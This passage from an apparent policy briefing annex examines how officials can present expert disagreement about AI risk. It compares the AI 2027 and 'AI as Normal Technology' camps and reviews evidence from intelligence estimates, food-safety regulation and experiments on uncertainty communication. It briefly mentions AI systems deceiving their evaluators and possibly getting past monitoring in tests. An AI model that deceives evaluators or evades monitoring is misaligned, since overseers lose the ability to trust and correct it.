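Authors from both sides met at a workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. That November, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points on which they agreed.

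A minister could act on the points both sides agree on without deciding which side is right. Both want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate AI systems, governments to hire enough technical staff to follow the industry, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also agree that today's systems should not control nuclear weapons or data centres, and that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave in line with people's values.

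The remaining disputes mostly concern what happens later. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, lists six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor that the group rejects, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that "speed limits" constrain its progress. Together with the joint statement, this list gives an official the main questions that divide the camps. The last column of the table below suggests what to watch for.

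| Disputed question | "AI as Normal Technology" | "AI 2027" | What to watch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happens once AI can do AI research? | A lack of real-world data and feedback limits progress | Progress accelerates dramatically | How much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies |
| What do high test scores mean? | Little about whether AI can do a person's job | Some tests show how close AI is to automating research | Whether companies using high-scoring systems need fewer people |
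| How fast will advanced AI spread? | Gradually, like earlier technologies | Quickly | How soon firms hand over whole jobs instead of single tasks |
| Can other controls work without alignment? | They can help to manage the risk | They will fail as AI becomes superhuman | Whether AI systems get past monitoring in tests |

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. This is the most valuable kind of crux for a briefing, because the camp chose it itself and cannot easily dismiss the result later.

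AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that Narayanan and Kapoor renamed after their essay, warns that a middle ground between the two positions is hard to find. If research either speeds up dramatically or doesn't, a compromise plan for a moderate speed-up may suit neither case.

### How the two sides have moved

The AI 2027 team has changed its forecasts more than once. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI matching top human experts at virtually everything. By the time of the joint statement, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. The team later reported that events were moving at about 65% of the pace it had predicted, according to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

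In November 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed direction. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Narayanan's view has changed less. In his July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and explained why he was not very worried about self-improving AI (Narayanan, 2026).

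The list of agreements is already out of date. In November 2025 both sides expected that AI matching top experts at nearly everything would probably not arrive before 2029, but some of the AI 2027 authors no longer expect this. Both sides also forecast that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself. OpenAI's mathematical result came ten months after that forecast, which now looks wrong, at least if mathematics counts as science. Opposed camps can make the same mistake, and officials should record the date of any agreement between them.

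### Dissent with a name on it

Governments have long attached names to disagreements. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence was inadequate, and the estimate named the bureau and printed its reasons. The bureau also thought certain aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were far more likely to be for artillery rockets than for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy agreed with the bureau about the tubes, but agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

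Readers of the full estimate could see which department disagreed, on what and why, but few people read it all. The State Department's warning that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex, about 60 pages from the claim. President George W. Bush repeated the claim in his January 2003 State of the Union address. A White House official later said that neither Bush nor the national security adviser had read the entire estimate, and the *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary.

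The CIA gave the public even less detail. In an unclassified version, it wrote that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. Instead of naming the departments on each side, it wrote that "most" specialists thought the tubes were for enriching uranium and "some" did not. Readers could not tell that the "some" included the government's own experts on uranium enrichment, at the Department of Energy.

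After the invasion, inspectors found no revived nuclear programme, so the State Department had been right to dissent on that question. But it had not dissented from the majority's mistaken view that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so being right on one question did not make it reliable on the others.

The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union on food risks, must by law publish minority opinions. Its scientific panels decide by majority, and members who disagree can explain why in the same document. In 2009, two members dissented from an opinion on genes that make some genetically modified plants resistant to antibiotics. They were less confident than their colleagues that the genes would cause no harm.

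The European Commission approved a genetically modified potato with such a gene in 2010, without first showing the 2009 opinion to the committees of national representatives that had been divided over the approval. Hungary sued, and in 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the approval because the Commission had not followed the proper procedure. The judges noted that the opinion contained minority views and expressed more uncertainty than earlier ones, so the committees might have reconsidered their position.

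Two scientists' reservations mattered because other governments had a formal role in the decision and a court could enforce it. Dissent about AI has no such protection. The rules of the International AI Safety Report allow dissent in a footnote or an appendix, where busy readers of the Iraq estimate didn't look. A better place for it is next to the disputed claim, in both the summary and the chapter.

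### Unequal camps

Describing two camps at equal length can make a small one look as large as a big one. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this in a 2016 paper, "Can Journalistic 'False Balance' Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?" Everyone in his experiments saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement than those who saw only the counts, even when the count was lopsided. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

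Printing the size of each camp may not be enough to prevent false balance, because Koehler's participants had the numbers and the comments still misled them. An official should probably also give the larger camp more space, or quote several of its members for each one from the smaller camp. This is difficult for AI because nobody has a good count. The official can either report survey percentages with their limits, such as Field's finding that 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, or admit that the sizes are unknown.

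The number of experts in each camp can't correct for unequal evidence, since a large camp may have weak arguments. The sceptics in the 2023 project complained that the case for catastrophe relied on theory, and the concerned participants replied that past experience is a poor guide to something so new. An official can mark each reason in a camp's entry as resting on experiments, historical comparison or theory. This would also prevent strong evidence for one of a camp's claims from seeming to support the others. For instance, evidence that AI systems can deceive their evaluators doesn't show that they could kill everyone.

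### People who fit no camp

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants whose views were far apart, which excluded experts in the middle, yet still concluded that they were measuring "many" sets of views instead of two. Where Narayanan and Kapoor belong depends on which camps are named. They criticize both fatalism and dismissiveness, so they fit neither of those camps, but they are one of the two sides in a contrast with AI 2027. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) rejects both AI 2027's position and Narayanan and Kapoor's, and argues that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet.

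The Iraq estimate suggests a remedy. It recorded the Department of Energy's view on the tubes separately from its view on the nuclear programme, so the department didn't have to join one side on everything. An official could likewise ask each expert about each crux and print the answers in a grid, with experts as rows and cruxes as columns. Camps would appear as blocks of similar rows, and a minister would see how many experts fit none of them. With hundreds of experts, the official could report the share who fit no camp.

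### Labels that people reject

Several of the "sceptics" in the 2023 project disliked the name. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another objected to the implication that only the other group was concerned. A minister told that sceptics doubt the danger might assume they oppose precautions, when some of them thought the risk was far too high.

"Normal technology" causes a different misunderstanding, which shows that even a label a camp chose for itself can mislead people who read nothing else. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* calls the phrase "very liable to being misinterpreted" and points out that Narayanan and Kapoor have had to explain that they don't mean "mundane or predictable".

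Labels that state the claim avoid most of this. "Forecasters who put the risk below 1% by 2100" is clumsier than "sceptics", but nobody in the group would object to it. Officials should also let members of each camp correct their own entry before it goes to the minister. The joint statement was written this way, with several rewrites until everyone involved thought it represented their views.

### Interests behind a view

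People in every camp can benefit if their view proves right or gets attention. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, and the AI Futures Project owes much of its prominence to AI 2027. Safety researchers depend on funders who think the danger is serious. Open Philanthropy, a major supporter of AI safety work, funded the 2023 project and helped choose its concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues disclose this, but a briefing that copies only the 20% and the 0.12% would omit it.

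Annex A warned in general terms that commercial interests influence what people in the AI industry say. A minister needs to see any relevant interests next to each view. The European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare their interests every year and publishes the declarations. An official could ask each expert for the same declaration and list employers, funders and significant shareholdings in the camp's entry.

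A minister can't tell from a declared interest which way to adjust an estimate. Someone at an AI company has reasons to talk up the technology, but also to play down its dangers to avoid regulation. The line declaring the interest should therefore state the facts and leave out any guess about motives.

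## How officials respond to each way of showing disagreement

A format that is fair to every expert can still fail, because ministers read forecasts with opinions of their own. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) studied this in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*. At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, they interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries, about half of them negotiators, and showed them climate models' conflicting forecasts of future warming.

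The policymakers first gave the probability that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100 if countries kept their promises on emissions. The researchers then described one possible path for emissions, and showed the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it. Each policymaker saw one of three charts, chosen at random:

- a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the mean
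- the same box, with a dot for each model outside it
- the same box, with a dot for every model

Afterwards everyone gave the four probabilities again, this time for that emissions path. About 19% adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them and 18% changed none of their answers. Most of the moves were small. In a preprint of the paper, Bosetti and colleagues measured the gap between two sets of probabilities on a scale where 0 means identical. The average gap between the policymakers' answers and the models' forecasts fell from 0.41 before they saw the chart to 0.32 afterwards. Their second answers were closer to their own first answers (a gap of 0.21) than to the models' forecasts.

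Some of this caution may have been reasonable, since a policymaker who knows the models' weaknesses has reason to discount them. But negotiators stayed further from the models than other policymakers did. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that the negotiators may have hesitated to move away from their country's negotiating position. A minister whose government has promised to attract AI companies could hesitate for a similar reason.

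### What the extra dots achieved

By one measure, showing every model helped. For each temperature range, Bosetti and colleagues checked whether a policymaker's second answer was closer to the models than the first. The chart with all 30 dots made this roughly 12 to 19 percentage points more likely than the box alone did, depending on the statistical adjustments. Adding dots only for the outliers made no difference.

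This is the best evidence that officials should see a full distribution, but it is not strong. When the researchers combined the four temperature ranges into one measure, the advantage of the full chart was too small to distinguish from chance. Only about 70 people saw each chart. The dots also brought no improvement for warming of more than 4°C, the most extreme of the four outcomes and so the most similar to an AI catastrophe. Everyone saw a box with a mean, so the experiment did not test how officials respond to a median alone, a description in words or named camps.

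In May 2016 the researchers repeated the experiment with business students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a mock climate negotiation. (The preprint gives their number as 140 in one place and 113 in another.) The students began with much the same beliefs as the policymakers but moved further towards the models' forecasts, and 25% adopted them almost exactly. The choice of chart made no significant difference to the students, so if the researchers had tested only them, they would have concluded that the format hardly matters.

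One possible reason is that the policymakers were more confident in their first answers, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4 for the students. People who are surer of their opinions may need to see more of the evidence before they change them.

### Percentages and phrases

Many officials avoid percentages because they fear that a number will make a guess look like a measurement. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages." *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether this fear is justified. The participants were 407 national security officials at two US military colleges, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel.

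The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if so, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read the same description with 65% and 80% in place of those words. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the raid and for waiting for more information.

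Percentages did not make officials readier to act, which counts against the claim that they create an illusion of rigour. At one college, where 199 officials read only the hostage story, average support for the raid was 5.33 with phrases and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. At the other college, where 208 officials read three different stories, percentages lowered average support by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Together, these results are good evidence that percentages do not make officials reckless, and weaker evidence that they make them cautious.

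Friedman and colleagues did not establish why support fell, but it may be because officials given numbers can calculate the raid's overall chance of success. Multiplying 65% by 80% gives only a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home. Officials can't do the same calculation with "likely" and "very likely", which together sound more promising than an even chance.

It is less clear what this caution would mean for AI. In the hostage story, the raid is the risky choice, but a minister who becomes more cautious about AI might delay either a new regulation or the use of a powerful system, which are nearly opposite policies.

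Percentages did cause trouble when the officials had to estimate probabilities themselves. Those who used percentages to answer questions about world affairs gave more extreme answers than colleagues who chose from seven set phrases, and their error scores were 14% worse. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the difference, which was not significant among the better half. Surveys of AI experts also use percentages, so some of their most extreme answers may partly reflect the answer format. Brief training might help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved officials' judgements.

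### How readers interpret likelihood terms

Readers do not share the writer's definitions of phrases such as "very likely". In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries, using 17 languages, to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) says that readers in every sample placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, but the great majority of readers took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

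These readers had the IPCC's table of definitions and still misread the terms, so printing a probability yardstick elsewhere in a document, as the Government Office for Science did in Annex A, is unlikely to be enough. A second group saw the numbers inside each sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". For the most extreme terms, this doubled the share of readers whose answers matched the official definition. It also made interpretations more similar across languages, which would help an international report on AI.

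Another remedy is to change the definitions to fit what people already think the words mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood them better than the scales of the IPCC and of US and British intelligence bodies. For the climate terms, about 40% of answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's, so most answers still fell outside the intended range.

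Misreading of this kind can also make experts seem to agree more than they do. Suppose one camp calls a catastrophe "very likely", meaning above 90%, and another calls it "very unlikely", meaning below 10%. Their estimates are at least 80 points apart. A minister who reads the phrases as 70% and 30% will see a gap of only 40 points and think both camps are less sure than they are.

### Experts who contradict each other

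Two experts could each tell a minister that the risk is between 1% and 20%, or one could say 1% and the other 20%. The lowest and highest figures are the same in both cases, but people react to them differently. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two sources that agreed but were vague to two that contradicted each other, and found the vague pair more credible. Smithson's explanation is that people who hear contradictory sources are not only unsure but also have to disagree with at least one of them.

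An exception that matters for AI was when the possible outcome was bad. Preferences were then split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was very probable, people preferred the sources that disagreed, perhaps because one of them offered some hope. They still found the conflicting sources less credible, so a minister might be willing to hear from experts who disagree about catastrophe but trust them less afterwards.

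The dislike of conflict also depends on having something to compare it with. In the experiments in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people overwhelmingly avoided a gamble with conflicting odds when the alternative was the same gamble with vague odds. When they chose between either gamble and a small certain payment, they treated conflict and vagueness alike. A minister who reads only a briefing on AI may not mind that the experts contradict each other, but she may mind more if she also reads a briefing on pandemics that gives one agreed range.

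Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, examined how the layout of forecasts affects readers' confidence. They gave 130 students three pairs of projections of sea-level rise at Californian ports over 50 years. The table shows the students' average confidence in their own best guess, on a seven-point scale, and the width of the range they considered likely.

| First scientist | Second scientist | Confidence | Width of students' range |
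| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–40 inches | 10–40 inches | 4.28 | 23.3 inches |
| 10 inches | 40 inches | 3.78 | 21.7 inches |
| 10–25 inches | 25–40 inches | 3.98 | 20.1 inches |

The students' best guess was about 25 inches in each case, so the disagreement affected their confidence but not their estimate. In all three cases, they also expected a narrower range than the 30 inches the scientists' figures covered. Their range was narrowest when the two forecasts met at 25 inches, perhaps because the students focused on the one value both scientists accepted. Officials who read a wide spread of AI estimates may similarly forget the highest and lowest ones.

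In a second study, Benjamin and Budescu varied how far the two ranges overlapped and collected 937 usable responses, mostly from a national online panel. Participants rated overlapping ranges much like full agreement, and ranges that only touched or were separate much like open conflict. On a chart with a row for each expert, wide, overlapping ranges can therefore make two people with very different best estimates seem broadly to agree. That is fair if the experts really are that unsure, but an official could also widen the ranges to hide a dispute.

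Baillon and colleagues (2012) found that when sources conflict, people give more weight to those that express certainty. On a panel where most members give cautious estimates, someone who puts the risk at zero or 99% may therefore influence a minister more than their argument deserves.

### What disagreement does to trust

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications, with 68 experiments and almost 39,000 participants. It compares messages describing disagreement among experts or studies with messages expressing uncertainty in other ways. Describing disagreement never made people more inclined to believe a message or follow its advice, and in 17 of the publications it made them less inclined to. Numerical ranges and probabilities had a positive effect in seven publications and a negative effect in none.

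Saying "estimates range from 0.1% to 80%" would probably reduce trust less than saying "experts disagree", so an official might consider it safer. But a minister could easily mistake the range for one agreed assessment. Giving both the range and the number of experts near each end would be more accurate, even if it is less reassuring.

The review also measures persuasion, which is not the purpose of a briefing. Gustafson and Rice count it as a negative effect when people believe a claim less after learning that experts dispute it, but that is often a sensible reaction. Their review covers messages to the public and leaves out charts, and they warn that many of the experiments were small.

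People's prior opinions often changed how they responded. One experiment in the review varied the share of experts said to agree on an environmental policy from 60% to 98%. Greater agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among those who did not, possibly because they suspected collusion. In another experiment, reports that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. Two ministers with different views on AI could likewise disagree more after reading the same page.

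### A question in the US Senate

American senators once asked experts about AI risk directly. On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum called "Risk, Alignment & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". According to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023), the invited speakers included Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe, and Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Yoshua Bengio also took part.

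People in the room told Axios that Schumer opened a Senate AI forum by asking all the participants for their "p(doom)", or probability of an AI disaster (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). One participant called the exercise "kind of surreal" and said that people gave widely varying answers or declined to give one.

That account comes from unnamed sources. The official record begins with *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), in which Schumer planned an hour on long-term risks and an hour on solutions. His office later published written statements from participants. In his closing statement, he turned to points on which "we can all agree". The first, which people with very different estimates of the risk could all accept, was that AI has great potential but poses both immediate and long-term risks.

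Schumer said afterwards that some participants he had expected to be very concerned about catastrophe turned out to be less alarmed. He may have learned this from the figures or from the two hours of discussion that followed. The following May, the Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer and three other senators, published a policy roadmap that drew on all nine of its forums. It is hard to tell whether the question about p(doom) influenced anything in the roadmap.

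The exercise had several faults as a measure of disagreement. Participants who answered aloud did so in front of rivals and potential funders, and later speakers could adjust their figures to fit earlier ones. By Axios's account, participants had to decide for themselves what counted as a disaster and by when. Schumer's staff could have avoided most of these problems by sending everyone a written question a week earlier, with a definition, a date and a box for people who preferred not to answer. The forum could then have opened with an anonymous chart of the replies, and the senators could have spent the first hour asking about the reasons behind them.

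### From climate and intelligence to AI

Of these experiments, only those by Bosetti and colleagues and by Friedman and colleagues included officials. The others mostly used students or members of the public, and the evidence is mixed on whether such people respond as officials do. In the hostage experiment, officials and online volunteers responded in broadly similar ways, but in the Paris experiment the choice of chart affected only the policymakers.

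The officials in Paris and at the two military colleges were not reading about AI, and some of the results are more likely than others to apply to it. The problem with likelihood terms probably applies, because documents on AI use the same terms. The tendency to hold on to prior beliefs probably applies too, though it may be weaker in ministers who are new to the subject.

The result on percentages applies less well to AI risk. Most of the probabilities in the hostage story were between 35% and 80%, a range people have some feel for. Estimates of AI catastrophe are often below 1%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's test of "1 in X" answers suggests that people handle such small probabilities badly. The story also gave one set of probabilities from analysts who apparently agreed, so the result shows how officials respond to uncertainty rather than disagreement.

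The disagreement in the Paris experiment was between climate models. The researchers could treat the models' forecasts as a standard and count movement towards them as an improvement. Experts on AI risk offer no such standard, so if a chart moved ministers towards the experts' average, nobody could say whether it had improved the ministers' judgement.

Researchers could avoid this problem by testing whether officials understand the disagreement instead of whether they accept the forecasts. Each official would see the same ten estimates in one randomly assigned format: a median, a chart, a description of camps, or a sentence with words such as "many". The officials would then say how many of the ten experts put the risk above 10%, what the lowest estimate was, and whether adding one more sceptic would change the panel's overall results much. The first two questions have correct answers, whatever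 the true risk from AI. The researchers could also ask whether the officials would fund a safety measure, to see if the format alone changes the decision.

Such a test would need more people than took part in Paris. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 65% in the share of officials who answer correctly, researchers would need about 170 people for each format, or 680 for all four. Recruiting that many is realistic, since Friedman's later study included almost three times as many officials.

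### Disagreement as a reason to wait

Politicians and lobbyists also use expert disagreement for their own purposes. Gustafson and Rice note that misinformation about tobacco and climate change has relied on the claim that the science is "unsettled". People who make this claim only have to show that experts still disagree about a danger, not that the danger is small.

Benjamin and Budescu describe an official assessment in North Carolina that projected a sea-level rise of 39 inches by 2100 on part of the coast, with a range from 15 to 55 inches. Groups worried that the forecast would damage the economy campaigned against it, and the authorities then banned policies based on the projections. Benjamin and Budescu blame the projection for being too precise about such a distant date. That may be part of the explanation, but the assessment did include a wide range. Better wording might not have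 prevented the ban, because the projection suggested that much valuable property would end up under water.

Waiting is sometimes the right decision. Suppose half of a minister's advisers put the risk of a catastrophe at 20% and the other half put it at zero, and she trusts them equally. A safety measure costs 1 unit and would save 4 on average if the first group is right, and nothing if the second is. If she acts now, the expected gain is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 unit. If a year of tests would show which group is right, she could wait and pay only if the first group is, for an expected gain of 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 units. Waiting is better unless the delay would destroy more than a quarter of the measure's benefit. But if the tests would not settle the question, she gains nothing by waiting.

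When a briefing reports disagreement, it should also state what new evidence officials expect and when, and what would be lost by waiting for it. Otherwise, a minister who would rather not decide can treat any dispute as a reason to delay. Even a minister with no such motive may want to wait, since percentages made some officials in the hostage experiment keener to gather more information.

Quantity words are the easiest format to use to justify delay. "Experts disagree about the risk" could describe a dispute between 0% and 1% or one between 10% and 50%. In the second case, every estimate is above the 5% at which the safety measure discussed earlier pays for itself, so the disagreement is no reason to delay it. A chart or a list of estimates lets the minister see this at once.

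Sorting experts into camps is also somewhat open to manipulation. Koehler's experiments on false balance suggest that an opponent of regulation could make the field look hopelessly divided by giving a small camp as much space as a large one.

### Quoting one side

Officials can also do the opposite and pretend that the disagreement does not exist. In 2025 Narayan told Parliament that "many experts" take loss of control seriously, which left out the disagreement, though he may only have been explaining why the government was paying attention. A minister who opposed regulation could have used the other half of the 2023 discussion paper's balanced wording just as easily and accurately.

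Each format offers different opportunities for this. The ratings below are judgements, not experimental results.

| Format | Exposure to delay | Exposure to selective quotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity words | High: the size of the dispute is unclear | High: a speaker can drop one "many" unnoticed |
| Median | Low, unless the figure looks negligible | Medium: "only 5%" or "as high as one in 20" |
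| Distribution | Medium: a wide spread can look like ignorance | Medium: a speaker can quote only the highest or lowest answer |
| Named camps | Medium: equal space exaggerates the split | Very high: each entry is a ready-made quotation |

Named camps are the easiest format to quote selectively because each entry has to make sense by itself, with its own experts and reasons. A minister's speechwriter can copy one entry and ignore the rest. But a journalist or opposition MP who has the full briefing can quickly find the camp that the speech left out. With quantity words, nobody outside the government can tell how many experts the minister ignored.

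People can still interpret numbers as they wish, although the evidence is divided. Gustafson and Rice cite a study in which people interpreted numerical ranges about climate change and gun control to suit their political outlook. The British experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) found little sign of this, even on global warming and immigration. But those experiments mostly concerned present-day facts, and a forecast of catastrophe leaves more room for interpretation.

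Officials can make selective quotation harder by stating in each camp's entry how many experts are in the other camp. For the panel of ten experts used earlier, the worried camp's entry might begin, "Four of the ten experts put the risk at 10% or more, while five put it at 1% or less." The sceptics' entry would begin with the same figures in the opposite order. A speechwriter could still quote only half the sentence, but would have to do so deliberately, and anyone with the briefing could show what was missing.
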